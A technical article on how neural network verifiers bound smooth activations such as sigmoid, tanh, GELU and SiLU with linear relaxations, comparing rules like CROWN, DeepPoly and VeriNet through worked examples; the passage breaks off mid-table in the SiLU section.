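# Linear bounds for smooth activations, max-pooling, softmax, products and normalization in neural network verification

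## What a linear bound is and why curved functions are harder than ReLU

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. The usual requirement is robustness, which for an image classifier means giving the same answer for a photograph and for every copy whose pixels differ by no more than some small amount. Testing cannot prove this, because the region contains too many images to run. One large family of verifiers encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two linear functions, one that never rises above the true value and one that never falls below it, and then does ordinary algebra with these functions.

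Much of the early work concerned a single nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Current networks contain many other nonlinear steps, and each needs its own linear bounds. Language models, for example, use smooth curves such as GELU and SiLU, and they also multiply, divide and normalize values.

### The verification task

A feed-forward network alternates linear and nonlinear steps. In a linear step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. In a nonlinear step, a fixed activation function transforms each of those results. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, state the verification task in the form most of the field uses. The input x ranges over a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each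 coordinate, and the verifier must prove that the output y satisfies a linear inequality aᵀy ≤ d for every x in that box.

Robustness fits this form. If the network scores class c highest on the original image, the verifier has to show that, for every other class t, the score of t minus the score of c stays below zero throughout the box. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) append these differences to the network as one more linear layer, which loses no precision.

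To prove the inequality, a verifier must show that the maximum of aᵀy − d over the box is not positive. Computing the exact maximum is NP-hard and usually infeasible. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022) describes the resulting trade-off, which is that a verifier can hardly be sound (everything it proves is true), complete (it proves everything that is true) and fast. Verifiers built on linear bounds give up completeness. They compute an upper bound on the maximum, and if that bound is zero or less, the property holds. If the bound is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the bound may be too loose. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) turns this test into a score by binary search over the size of the region. The score, called the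 certified radius, is the largest perturbation size for which the proof succeeds.

All of this rests on the bounds for the individual operations. Let z be the value that enters a nonlinear function σ, and suppose the verifier knows that z stays between l and u; this range is the neuron's input interval. A linear relaxation of σ is a pair of lines with

lower line(z) ≤ σ(z) ≤ upper line(z) for all z in [l, u].

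The words "for all" carry the weight. A bound is sound only if it holds at every point of the interval without exception, and a line that clears the curve at a thousand sampled points may still cut through it between two of them. For particular functions and carefully built lines a handful of points can be enough. *Certified but Private* (2026), which puts this kind of verification inside a cryptographic proof system, arranges its lines so that checking four points settles the matter, with separate constructions for ReLU and for S-shaped functions such as sigmoid and tanh. (All this is soundness in exact arithmetic; rounding on a real machine is a further problem.)

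### Back-substitution

To see how the lines combine, suppose the quantity to bound from above is 3h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂. The coefficient of h₁ is positive, so putting in something larger than h₁ can only raise the total, and the upper line for h₁ is the right replacement. The coefficient of h₂ is negative. Here it takes something smaller than h₂ to raise the total, so the lower line goes in. The general rule, for an upper bound on c·h, is

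- c·h ≤ c·(upper line) if c ≥ 0,
- c·h ≤ c·(lower line) if c < 0,

and for a lower bound the two lines change places.

The expression is now linear in z₁ and z₂. Each of these is a weighted sum of values from the layer before, so the verifier can substitute the sums exactly and collect terms. It then applies the sign rule to the previous layer's nonlinear functions and continues backward until only the network's input x remains. To maximize the resulting linear function over a box, the verifier sets each coordinate to its upper limit where the coefficient is positive and to its lower limit where it is negative. Kern and colleagues prove the procedure sound using the invariant that every replacement yields an expression at least as large as the one before it, so the last is at least as large as the first.

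As LeCates and Wu point out, a neuron's lower line affects the upper bound on the output when the accumulated coefficient is negative, so a poor lower or upper line can loosen either bound on the output.

The input intervals must also be computed. The precise method treats each earlier neuron as if it were the output and runs the same procedure on it, once for an upper bound and once for a lower bound, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Interval arithmetic, which pushes numerical ranges forward through the network, is faster. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) combine the two, using intervals for the inner layers and back-substitution for the last step, though they warn that interval bounds can be very loose. They also extend back-substitution from simple chains of layers to any network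 that can be described as a graph of operations. Each operation needs only a rule that turns a linear bound in its output into a linear bound in its inputs, so most of the difficulty of adding a new operation lies in finding that rule.

### Why it pays to keep x in the bound

Let f(x) = sigmoid(x) − 0.2x for x between 0 and 2, where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Expressions like this arise when a network adds a layer's input to its output.

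Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The sigmoid ranges from 0.5 to 0.881 and −0.2x ranges from −0.4 to 0, so the sum lies between 0.10 and 0.88. These bounds are sound but very wide, because replacing each term with an interval discards the fact that both depend on the same x. The sum could reach 0.88 only if x were 2 in the sigmoid and 0 in the other term.

Linear bounds keep it. On [0, 2] the sigmoid is concave, which means that it bends downward, so its chord (the straight line through its values at the two ends) lies below it and any tangent line lies above it. The chord is 0.5 + 0.1904x and the tangent at x = 1 is 0.5344 + 0.1966x. Subtracting 0.2x from each gives

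0.5 − 0.0096x ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.5344 − 0.0034x.

The x-terms almost cancel, so what remains varies little over the interval. The final step gives a lower bound of 0.4808, at x = 2, and an upper bound of 0.5344, at x = 0.

We find the true range by setting the derivative to zero, which gives s(1 − s) = 0.2, where s = sigmoid(x). The solution in the interval is s = 0.7236, or x = 0.962, where f reaches its maximum of 0.5311. The minimum is at the right end of the interval.

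| | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.1000 | 0.8808 | 0.7808 |
| Chord and tangent | 0.4808 | 0.5344 | 0.0536 |
| True range | 0.4808 | 0.5311 | 0.0503 |

The interval bound is more than fifteen times too wide, while the two lines overshoot by about 7 per cent. We could prove f(x) ≤ 0.6 with the lines but not with the intervals. The difference matters more in a deep network because the imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

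### What ReLU makes easy

ReLU has one kink, always at zero. If the input interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the function is linear there and the relaxation is exact. If l < 0 < u, the upper line is the chord, u(z − l)/(u − l), and no other sound upper line is lower anywhere in the interval. The lower line is αz, where any slope α from 0 to 1 is sound. Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the function. On large networks for two standard image datasets, this choice raised the average certified radius by 19 to 26 per cent over an earlier method, Fast-Lin, which forces both lines to have the same slope. A later refinement, α-CROWN, tunes each α by gradient descent to improve the output bound, and the result stays sound because α stays between 0 and 1. LeCates and Wu note that α-CROWN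 underlies the two best performers in the last two editions of the field's annual competition. The absolute value function also has a single kink at zero and is just as convenient. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives its lower line as αz with α anywhere from −1 to 1.

### What fails for curved functions

A line that bounds a curved function tightly on one interval can be loose on another. The tangent to the sigmoid at x = 1 is a good upper bound on [0, 2]. On [0, 6] it is still sound but of little use at the right end, where it reaches 1.71 while the sigmoid stays below 1. Verifiers therefore typically set each line's slope and intercept from the concrete bounds on the operation's input, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes for transformer networks.

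Extending the interval to the left is worse, because on [−3, 2] the tangent at x = 1 is not a sound upper bound. At x = −3 its value is −0.055, which is below the sigmoid's 0.047. The sigmoid is convex (it bends upward) left of zero and concave right of it, so a line that was safe on the concave side can cross the curve once the interval includes both sides. A sound upper line can start at the left end of the curve and touch it again near x = 1.26. Zhang and colleagues find this point by solving an equation with binary search, and the verifier may have to repeat such a search for every neuron whose interval straddles zero. GELU and SiLU also have a dip below zero.

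Bounds on curved functions are also harder to tune. With ReLU, one can change the slope α alone, but changing the slope for a curved function generally requires a new offset to keep the line from crossing the curve. Kern and colleagues argue that using sampling or a logic solver to re-establish soundness at every step of a gradient search takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Luna, the bound propagator that LeCates and Wu released in 2026, tunes slopes for ReLU but offers only fixed lines for the sigmoid.

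Some operations also take several inputs. A product xy depends on two values. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, and each probability depends on every score in the list. For these operations, the input interval becomes a box, and the two lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

Max-pooling, which returns the largest of several inputs, is piecewise linear like ReLU, which is the maximum of one input and zero. It still belongs with these operations because choosing good planes over a box of several dimensions is hard. With two free inputs, the kink runs along the line where they are equal, and that line can cross the box almost anywhere.

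### Envelopes, and why one line per side

The tightest convex relaxation of any single operation is the region between its convex and concave envelopes. The convex envelope of a function on a region is the greatest convex function that lies nowhere above it, and the concave envelope is the least concave function that lies nowhere below it. For the sigmoid on [0, 2], the convex envelope is the chord and the concave envelope is the sigmoid itself. A single line therefore matches the lower envelope exactly, but any linear upper bound is looser than the upper envelope. When the interval extends well to both sides of the inflection point, each envelope is part straight line and part curve. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this for tanh. The maximum of two inputs is convex, so its lower envelope is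 the function itself.

Every sound upper line lies on or above the concave envelope, because a line is concave. Several lines together would therefore follow the envelope more closely than one. Verifiers mostly keep only one, because back-substitution works only if each replacement leaves a single linear expression. With two upper lines per neuron, each replacement would have two candidates, and a hundred neurons would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A linear programming solver can take all the lines as constraints at once, but it is much slower. Kern and colleagues note that with exactly one line on each side, back-substitution gives the same bound as the solver under mild conditions.

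Bounding an activation with a single line instead of its full envelope seems to lose little precision on ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the problem with full envelopes, and the certified radii were only slightly larger than those from a much faster method by Wong and Kolter. The smallest perturbations at which an attack succeeded were still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radii certified with full envelopes. The full envelope is optimal for one layer's operation considered alone, not for the network as a whole. The experiment did not include networks with curved activations, where the loss from using a single line may differ.

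### Where researchers differ

When a verifier keeps only one line per side, the best line can depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's value. Most methods choose the lines that minimize the area between them over the input interval. In the worked example, the tangent at the midpoint x = 1 encloses the least area of all upper lines for the sigmoid on [0, 2], but the tangent at x = 0.962 gives a better bound on f. Its slope is exactly 0.2, so the x-terms cancel and the upper bound falls from 0.5344 to the true maximum of 0.5311. This is the argument for fitting lines to the network's output, by letting an optimizer adjust a free parameter in a family of sound lines.

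Researchers also disagree about whether the lines should be derived by hand or automatically. Experts have traditionally derived them by hand, one function at a time, which is laborious, though a good derivation is fast to evaluate. Kern and colleagues count 1,340 lines of code for the relaxations of a set of one-input functions in α-CROWN, and 154 for the same set in their own system. Their system needs only the points where the function's slope equals a given value, or a limit on how steep the function can get.

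The bounds also depend on what the verifier treats as one operation. For SiLU, which is x·sigmoid(x), it can bound the sigmoid and then the product, using rules it already has, or it can bound the whole function as a single curve. Bounding in parts extends easily to new functions, but it can lose the dependence between the parts, just as the interval calculation above lost the dependence on x.

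## One best pair of lines per neuron: sigmoid and tanh

Most verifiers choose a neuron's two lines using only the function and its input interval. The reasoning is that all the looseness in the output bound starts as a gap between some neuron's lines and its curve, so smaller gaps at every neuron should give a tighter output bound. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the CROWN verifier in 2018, note that many pairs of lines are valid but that ideally they should lie close to the function.

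Choosing the lines separately for each neuron is also practical. The lines depend only on two numbers, l and u, so a program can compute them for a whole layer in parallel, and they stay the same when the user asks about a different output. Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the verifier DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), and it works neuron by neuron for this reason. When discussing ReLU, they mention the alternative of minimizing the volume of the whole set of values that a layer can produce, but reject it because it takes too much computation. It would also no longer treat each neuron separately.

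Curved functions add little to the running time. On six-layer image classifiers with 2,048 neurons per layer, CROWN took 16 to 25 per cent longer with tanh or arctan than with ReLU. On smaller three-layer networks, it took 28 to 40 per cent longer.

The sigmoid σ can serve as the example throughout because tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, with tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. If the line a + sz lies above the sigmoid on [2l, 2u], then 2a − 1 + 4sz lies above tanh on [l, u]. The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 1/4 at the inflection point z = 0 and decreases symmetrically on both sides.

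### Intervals on one side of zero

If l ≥ 0, the sigmoid is concave on the whole interval, so the chord serves as the lower line and a tangent as the upper line, as in the worked example on [0, 2]. The chord is the tightest lower line at every point of the interval, because a sound lower line cannot lie above the curve at either endpoint. The upper line can be the tangent at any point of the interval, and that point still has to be chosen.

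If u ≤ 0, the sigmoid is convex on the interval, so the chord is the upper line and the tangent at any point in the interval is a lower line.

### Intervals that cross zero

When l < 0 < u, the chord may cut through the curve. A comparison of slopes settles whether it does. Let k be the slope of the chord, k = (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l). Then

- the chord is a sound upper line exactly when σ′(u) ≥ k,
- the chord is a sound lower line exactly when σ′(l) ≥ k.

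To prove the first rule, let g be the sigmoid minus the chord, so g is zero at l and u. Suppose σ′(u) ≥ k, which means g′(u) ≥ 0. On [0, u], g is concave, so it lies on or below its tangent at u, which is at most zero to the left of u. So g ≤ 0 on [0, u]. On [l, 0], g is convex and at most zero at both ends, so it is at most zero in between. If σ′(u) < k, then g is positive just to the left of u, and the chord is not an upper bound. The second rule follows by symmetry.

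The two conditions cannot both hold, because the curve would then have to be a straight line. If neither holds, the verifier needs a tangent on each side.

The same test also works for intervals that do not cross zero. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to classify all intervals, following the earlier verifiers VeriNet and DeepCert. CROWN instead classifies intervals by the signs of l and u. If an interval crosses zero, CROWN first tries a tangent, then uses the chord if the tangent point is outside the interval. For these functions, this is equivalent to the same test.

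Where the chord fails as an upper line, CROWN uses the line that starts on the curve at the left end and touches it again at some point d > 0. The slope of the line from l to d must equal the slope of the curve at d:

(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d).

This equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. Let

F(d) = σ′(d)(d − l) − (σ(d) − σ(l)).

At d = 0 this is positive, because the sigmoid is steepest there. It falls as d grows, since its derivative is σ″(d)(d − l) and σ″(d) is negative for d > 0. At d = u it is negative whenever the chord has failed the test. So there is exactly one solution, d\*, between 0 and u, and bisection can find it to any accuracy.

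By symmetry, the lower line passes through the right end of the curve and touches the curve at a point d < 0.

### Stopping the search on the sound side

This kind of search never reaches d\* exactly. It stops with a small bracket [a, b] around d\*, and only one end of the bracket gives a sound line. Which end that is depends on how the program builds the line.

The tangent at the point the program found always lies above the concave part of the curve, so it only needs to be checked at the left end, l. At l, the tangent at d is −F(d) above the curve, and this height is zero or positive only if d ≥ d\*. The program must therefore use b, the right end of the bracket, because b is never less than d\*.

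Suppose instead that the program draws a line from the left end of the curve with slope σ′(d), as Zhang and colleagues write it in their 2018 paper. The line must then be steep enough to stay above the curve near d\*. The slope falls as d grows, so the safe choice for d is the smaller endpoint, a.

The interval [−2, 3] shows how much this can matter. After four halvings of [0, 3] the bracket is [0.75, 0.9375].

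- The tangent at 0.9375 has the value 0.1246 at z = −2, just above the sigmoid's 0.1192, so it is sound. The tangent at 0.75 has the value 0.0800 there and is unsound.
- A line from the left end with slope σ′(0.75) = 0.2179 is sound. With slope σ′(0.9375) = 0.2022 it reaches 0.7132 at z = 0.9375, where the sigmoid is 0.7186, so it is unsound.

Twenty more halvings would shrink these errors to less than a millionth, but the wrong end would still give an unsound line. (Rounding can also push a line across the curve, even when the search stops on the correct side.)

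### Two worked intervals

On [−2, 3] the chord has slope 0.1667. The sigmoid's slope is smaller at both endpoints, 0.1050 on the left and 0.0452 on the right, so the chord is neither a sound upper bound nor a sound lower bound. Instead, each bounding line passes through one endpoint and is tangent to the curve at another point.

On [−4, 1] the chord has slope 0.1426. The sigmoid's slope at the right end is 0.1966, which is larger, so the chord is the upper line. The sigmoid's slope at the left end is 0.0177, which is smaller than the chord's, so the lower line has to be a tangent.

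| Interval | Line | Construction | Slope | Intercept | Largest gap to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 3] | Upper | Through the left end, touching at 0.917 | 0.2041 | 0.5273 | 0.187 at z = 3 |
| [−2, 3] | Lower | Through the right end, touching at −1.264 | 0.1717 | 0.4374 | 0.125 at z = 1.26 |
| [−4, 1] | Upper | Chord | 0.1426 | 0.5884 | 0.192 at z = −1.57 |
| [−4, 1] | Lower | Through the right end, touching at −0.488 | 0.2357 | 0.4954 | 0.465 at z = −4 |

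The equation for the upper line contains l but not u, so the first line in the table also applies on [−2, 2]. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give the same slope and intercept, to three decimal places, for VeriNet on that interval.

The last line in the table is a poor lower bound. It follows the curve closely near z = 1 but falls to −0.447 at z = −4, although the sigmoid is never negative. The lower line doesn't have to pass through the right end. Any tangent that touches the curve between −4 and −0.488 is also sound, so we can choose a better one.

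### Why the midpoint tangent encloses the least area

On [0, 2], as on any interval where the curve is concave, the tangent at the midpoint encloses the least area of all upper lines. Let m = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint. The area beneath a line over [l, u] is that of a trapezoid, which equals the width u − l times the line's height at m. The area beneath the curve doesn't depend on the line, so the upper line that encloses the least area is the sound line that is lowest at m.

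On a concave stretch, every sound upper line must be at least as high as σ(m) at the midpoint m. The tangent at m has this height there, while a tangent at any other point lies strictly above the curve at m. The midpoint tangent therefore encloses the least area of all sound upper lines. Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit VeriNet's developers with proving this.

The argument extends to intervals that cross zero. If the tangent at m is sound, it is again the best upper line. If it is not, the endpoint tangent, which meets the curve at l and d\*, is the best when m lies between those two points. Every sound upper line must lie on or above the curve at l and d\*, and therefore on or above the segment between them. No sound line can then be lower at m than the endpoint tangent, so the endpoint tangent encloses the least area.

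On [−2, 3], the upper line meets the curve at −2 and 0.917, and the lower line meets it at −1.264 and 3. The midpoint, 0.5, lies between the two points in each pair, so both endpoint tangents are the best available by area.

The tangent to the sigmoid at −1.5, the midpoint of [−4, 1], is a sound lower line, 0.4061 + 0.1491z. Its largest gap from the sigmoid is 0.208, less than half that of the endpoint tangent in the table.

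DeepCert uses a slightly different line in such cases, a tangent parallel to the chord. On [−4, 1] it touches the curve at −1.57 and leaves a gap of 0.192 at both ends. This makes the largest gap as small as possible, because a line that came closer at both ends would rise above the curve at −1.57. The enclosed area is almost the same as with the midpoint tangent, so the two rules differ little on a single neuron.

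### Rules that keep the output range exact

The tangents above can exceed the sigmoid's true range. On [−2, 3], the upper line reaches 1.139 at z = 3, where the sigmoid is 0.953. Several verifiers instead use lines that never exceed this range.

DeepZ stores each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of "noise symbols", which are unknowns between −1 and 1 that several neurons can share. The output of a sigmoid must take the same form, so it is written as a multiple of the input plus a constant, plus a multiple of one new noise symbol to cover the error. This describes a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. Singh and colleagues also require the lowest value in the band to be σ(l) and the highest to be σ(u).

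The lower line then starts on the curve at the left end, and the upper line ends on the curve at the right end. The vertical distance between them is

σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l),

which shrinks as λ grows. The largest sound value is λ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)). Singh and colleagues prove that this gives the least area, but only among parallel lines that keep the output range exact. On [−2, 3] the slope is 0.0452 and the lines are 0.607 apart.

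DeepPoly, a later verifier that does not need parallel lines, uses the chord as one line when the interval lies on one side of zero. The other line keeps DeepZ's slope, the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints. On [0, 2] the chord is the diagonal of DeepZ's parallelogram, so DeepPoly encloses half the area. When the interval crosses zero, both lines are the same as DeepZ's.

This rule requires no search and is easy to prove sound. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) reuses it and gives a short argument for soundness. The slope of the curve increases up to zero and decreases afterwards, so its minimum over the interval is at one of the ends. A line that starts on the curve at l and has this minimum slope therefore stays on or below the curve throughout the interval. The same argument, working backward from u, shows that the upper line stays on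 or above the curve.

CROWN and DeepPoly use very different lines for the sigmoid. On [−2, 3], the area between DeepPoly's lines is almost six times the area between CROWN's. LeCates and Wu describe the two analyses as equivalent, which is fair for how they combine lines across layers but not for the sigmoid lines themselves.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues keep the exact range but give each line the slope of the curve at its own end. When the chord can be neither the upper nor the lower line, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l. They call a line neuron-wise tightest if it matches the curve at the relevant end (u for an upper line, l for a lower one) and encloses the least area among such lines. This standard of tightness differs from VeriNet's, which minimizes the area without requiring the line to match the curve at that end.

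### Parallel tangents for training

Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, avoid CROWN's search for another reason. They use the bounds while training a network, so they wanted a formula for each of the lines' coefficients that they could differentiate. They also give both lines the same slope, which they say can save up to three quarters of the memory needed to compute the slopes.

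When the interval crosses zero, their method takes the slope k of the chord and draws the two tangents with that slope. The touching points have a closed form. Setting s(1 − s) = k gives s = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2, and the touching points are z = ln(s/(1 − s)). On [−2, 3] they are ±1.317, and the lines are

0.4308 + 0.1667z and 0.5692 + 0.1667z.

The two lines are 0.138 apart, compared with 0.607 for DeepZ, which also uses parallel lines. Most of DeepZ's looseness on this interval therefore comes from its second requirement, the exact output range. Liu and colleagues' upper line reaches 1.069 at z = 3.

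The next table gives the area between each rule's two lines on three intervals. The last row is for the exact envelopes.

| Rule | [0, 2] | [−2, 3] | [−4, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 0.342 | 3.037 | 3.124 |
| DeepPoly | 0.171 | 3.037 | 3.124 |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | 0.171 | 2.290 | 1.562 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.082 | 0.692 | 1.039 |
| CROWN | 0.081 to 0.171 | 0.531 | 1.163 |
| DeepCert | 0.082 | 0.531 | 0.962 |
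| VeriNet | 0.081 | 0.531 | 0.960 |
| Exact envelopes | 0.053 | 0.389 | 0.585 |

CROWN has a range of areas on [0, 2] because it allows any tangent there. On [−4, 1], Liu and colleagues' simple formula gives a smaller area than CROWN's search because CROWN requires a line through the right endpoint.

Area weights every point of the interval equally, but the worst case for the whole network may put the neuron at one end. On [−2, 3], DeepPoly's upper line is exact at z = 3, while VeriNet's is 0.187 too high. At z = 0, VeriNet's line is 0.027 too high and DeepPoly's is 0.317 too high. The interval alone is not enough to tell which point will matter, and certified radii in experiments do not simply follow the order of the table.

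### What two lines lose against the exact envelope

Researchers in global optimization, who look for the true optimum of non-convex problems, work with the exact envelopes of such functions. In *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, Carrasco and Muñoz (2024) describe the concave envelope of an S-shaped function as a "secant" from the left end of the curve to what they call the tie point, followed by the function itself.

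When the input interval of a smooth function contains its inflection point, the tie point is the d\* of CROWN's equation, or u if the chord is sound. The convex envelope follows from the concave one, because if σ(z) is S-shaped, so is −σ(−z), and reflecting the concave envelope of −σ(−z) through the origin gives the convex envelope of σ(z).

An endpoint tangent therefore matches the envelope where the envelope is straight and departs from it only where the envelope curves. On [−2, 3], the upper line coincides with the concave envelope up to z = 0.917, then separates from it, and the gap reaches 0.187 at z = 3. The lower line has much less error because the convex envelope is straight from −1.264 to 3. The two lines enclose 36 per cent more area than the envelopes.

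On [−4, 1] the upper line is the chord, which matches the concave envelope exactly. The convex envelope is curved over a long stretch, so a single lower line fits it less closely. Even with the midpoint tangent as the lower line, the area between the two lines is 64 per cent larger than the area between the envelopes. With CROWN's endpoint tangent, it is nearly twice the area between the envelopes.

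Curved bounds could recover some of this. Zhang and colleagues extended CROWN to parabolic bounds, but substituting these into the previous layer produces a quadratic expression whose maximum is generally hard to find. To avoid this when maximizing, they use parabolas only where these make the expression concave, and straight lines elsewhere. The substitution also stops after one layer, so in deeper networks the verifier uses the ranges already computed for the layer before. They tested the extension only on ReLU networks.

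Even the exact envelope of the sigmoid is somewhat loose, because it is computed from only the sum z that enters the neuron, not the separate inputs that make up z. Carrasco and Muñoz therefore derive the envelope of the combined function σ(w·x + b) over a box of inputs x. One of their examples has two inputs between 0 and 1, weights 10 and 5, and b = −10, so z ranges from −10 to 5.

At the corner where the first input is 0 and the second is 1, z = −5 and the sigmoid is 0.007. The envelope in z alone allows a value of 0.370, because at z = −5 it is the straight segment that starts at z = −10. The envelope over the box equals the function at every corner, so it gives 0.007. The two envelopes differ because the corner is not an average of other points in the box, even though its z is an average of other values of z.

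Their formula computes this envelope recursively, setting one input at a time to its limit. For n inputs, it needs at most n one-dimensional envelopes. An optimization solver can add planes from the envelope wherever its current solution violates it. Back-substitution can keep only one plane on each side, so it would still have to choose which planes to keep.

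## Bounds worked out by hand for GELU, SiLU and other non-monotone functions

The rules for sigmoid and tanh assume a curve that always rises and has one inflection point. Two of the most common activation functions in current networks break both assumptions:

- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x,
- SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Some papers call it Swish.

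The language models BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, and so does the original Vision Transformer. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen language models use SiLU in units that multiply its output by a second value, and Google's Gemma models use GELU in the same way.

Far from zero, both functions behave like ReLU. For large positive x, the second factor is close to 1 and the output is close to x, and for large negative x, the output is close to 0. In between, both curves dip below zero before they rise.

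### The shape of the two curves

Let φ be the normal density, which is the derivative of Φ. Since φ′(x) = −xφ(x), differentiating GELU twice gives

GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x),
GELU″(x) = φ(x)(2 − x²).

The density is always positive, so the second derivative has the same sign as 2 − x². GELU is therefore convex between −√2 and √2 and concave on either side. The same calculation for SiLU gives σ′(x)(2 − x·tanh(x/2)), which has the same sign pattern, but with inflection points farther from zero.

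| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at | −0.752 | −1.278 |
| Minimum value | −0.170 | −0.278 |
| Inflection points | ±1.414 | ±2.399 |
| Range of slopes | −0.129 to 1.129 | −0.100 to 1.100 |

Both functions also satisfy f(−x) = f(x) − x, because Φ(−x) = 1 − Φ(x) and the sigmoid has the same property. If the line a + sx lies above f on [l, u], then a + (1 − s)x lies above f on [−u, −l], and likewise for lower lines. This halves the number of cases to work out.

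### How the S-shaped rules fail

The sigmoid's slope test, which compares the chord's slope with the curve's slope at each end, can fail for GELU. On [−3, −0.5], the chord has slope −0.060, and GELU's slope is larger at both ends, −0.012 on the left and 0.133 on the right. The test would therefore accept the chord as both the upper and the lower line, but it is neither. At x = −2, GELU is −0.046, above the chord's −0.064, and at x = −0.75, GELU is −0.170, below the chord's −0.139.

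The endpoints no longer give the output range either. On [−3, 2], GELU is −0.004 at the left end and 1.954 at the right, but its minimum is −0.170. A rule like DeepPoly's, which treats the value at l as the lowest output, would therefore start from the wrong minimum. A program has to check whether the minimum lies inside the interval and store the minimum value rounded down, since that value has no simple closed form.

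### The cases for GELU

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added tunable GELU bounds to α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on CROWN. It divides the problem into cases by the signs of l and u.

If the interval lies on one side of zero, it contains at most one inflection point. For l ≥ 0 the curve is S-shaped, with its inflection at √2 instead of 0, and the sigmoid rules apply unchanged. For u ≤ 0 the curve is concave first and then convex, and the identity above converts the lines. On [−3, −0.5], the upper line passes through the right end of the curve and touches the curve near −2.11. The lower line passes through the left end and touches the curve near −0.98.

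When the interval [l, u] crosses zero, the upper line is always the chord. Shi and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. For x between 0 and u, Φ(x) ≤ Φ(u), so GELU(x) ≤ Φ(u)x. For x between l and 0, Φ(x) ≥ Φ(l), and multiplying by a negative x reverses the inequality, so GELU(x) ≤ Φ(l)x. These two linear bounds meet at zero, and the right one is steeper, so they form a convex function. This function equals GELU at l and u, so the two have the same chord. A convex function never rises above its chord, so GELU doesn't either. No concave upper bound can be lower than the chord, so the chord is the exact concave envelope.

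The lower line is a tangent at some point α in the convex middle part. It lies below the curve throughout that part. On the outer parts the curve is concave, so the gap between the curve and the line is concave too, and its smallest value is at one end of the part. It is therefore enough to check the line at l and u. Moving α to the right lowers the tangent at l and raises it at u, so the sound values of α form a single range. At one limit of the range the tangent passes through the left end of the curve, and at the other it passes through the right end. Shi and colleagues find both limits by binary search. (If an end of the interval already lies in the convex part, the limit is that end.)

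The range always contains α = 0, because the tangent there is x/2 and GELU(x) − x/2 = x(Φ(x) − 1/2) is never negative. A program that stops its search early should therefore keep the end of the bracket nearer zero.

On [−3, 2], the tangent point α can lie between −0.976 and 1.181. The tangent at the midpoint, −0.088 + 0.133x, encloses the least area. The tangent at −0.752 is the constant −0.170, which is the function's exact minimum. Either may be better for the network as a whole, so Shi and colleagues let an optimizer tune α.

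They tested this on four-layer image classifiers, using 100 images per network that plain CROWN had failed to verify. With tuned bounds and no splitting of ranges, α,β-CROWN verified 44, 33 and 27 images for networks with 100, 200 and 500 neurons per layer. Tuning α can therefore help, but the results don't measure how often it would do so on an unselected set of images.

### SiLU as a product and as one curve

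The chord argument requires only that Φ is increasing, and the tangent argument requires only the concave–convex–concave shape. SiLU has the same shape, and its sigmoid factor is also increasing, so the same construction works with different constants.

A verifier without a rule for SiLU can still bound it by bounding the sigmoid and then its product with x. For x in [−3, 2], the sigmoid ranges from 0.0474 to 0.8808. Multiplying the two intervals gives a range from −3 × 0.8808 = −2.6424 to 2 × 0.8808 = 1.7616. The upper limit is exact, but the lower limit is more than nine times as far below zero as the true minimum of −0.2785, because it multiplies x = −3 by the sigmoid's value at x = 2.

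Linear bounds might be expected to repair this, as they did for sigmoid(x) − 0.2x. Write y for σ(x). The standard lower bounds for the product xy over the rectangle are two planes,

xy ≥ 0.0474x − 3y + 0.1423,
xy ≥ 0.8808x + 2y − 1.7616.

The first plane contains −3y, so the sign rule requires the sigmoid's upper line. On [−3, 2] the line through the left end is 0.5626 + 0.1717x, the mirror image of the lower line found earlier on [−2, 3]. Substituting it gives −1.5456 − 0.4678x, which falls to −2.4812 at x = 2, barely better than the interval bound. Treating the second plane in the same way gives −4.68 at x = −3.

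Any mixture of the two planes is also sound, and Shi and colleagues let an optimizer choose the proportions. With the sigmoid lines held fixed, the mixture that gives the best bound on the minimum is the constant −1.2942.

| Method on [−3, 2] | Lower line | Upper line | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | – | – | −2.6424 | 1.7616 |
| Product, one plane per side | −1.5456 − 0.4678x | 1.0304 + 0.3909x | −2.4812 | 1.8122 |
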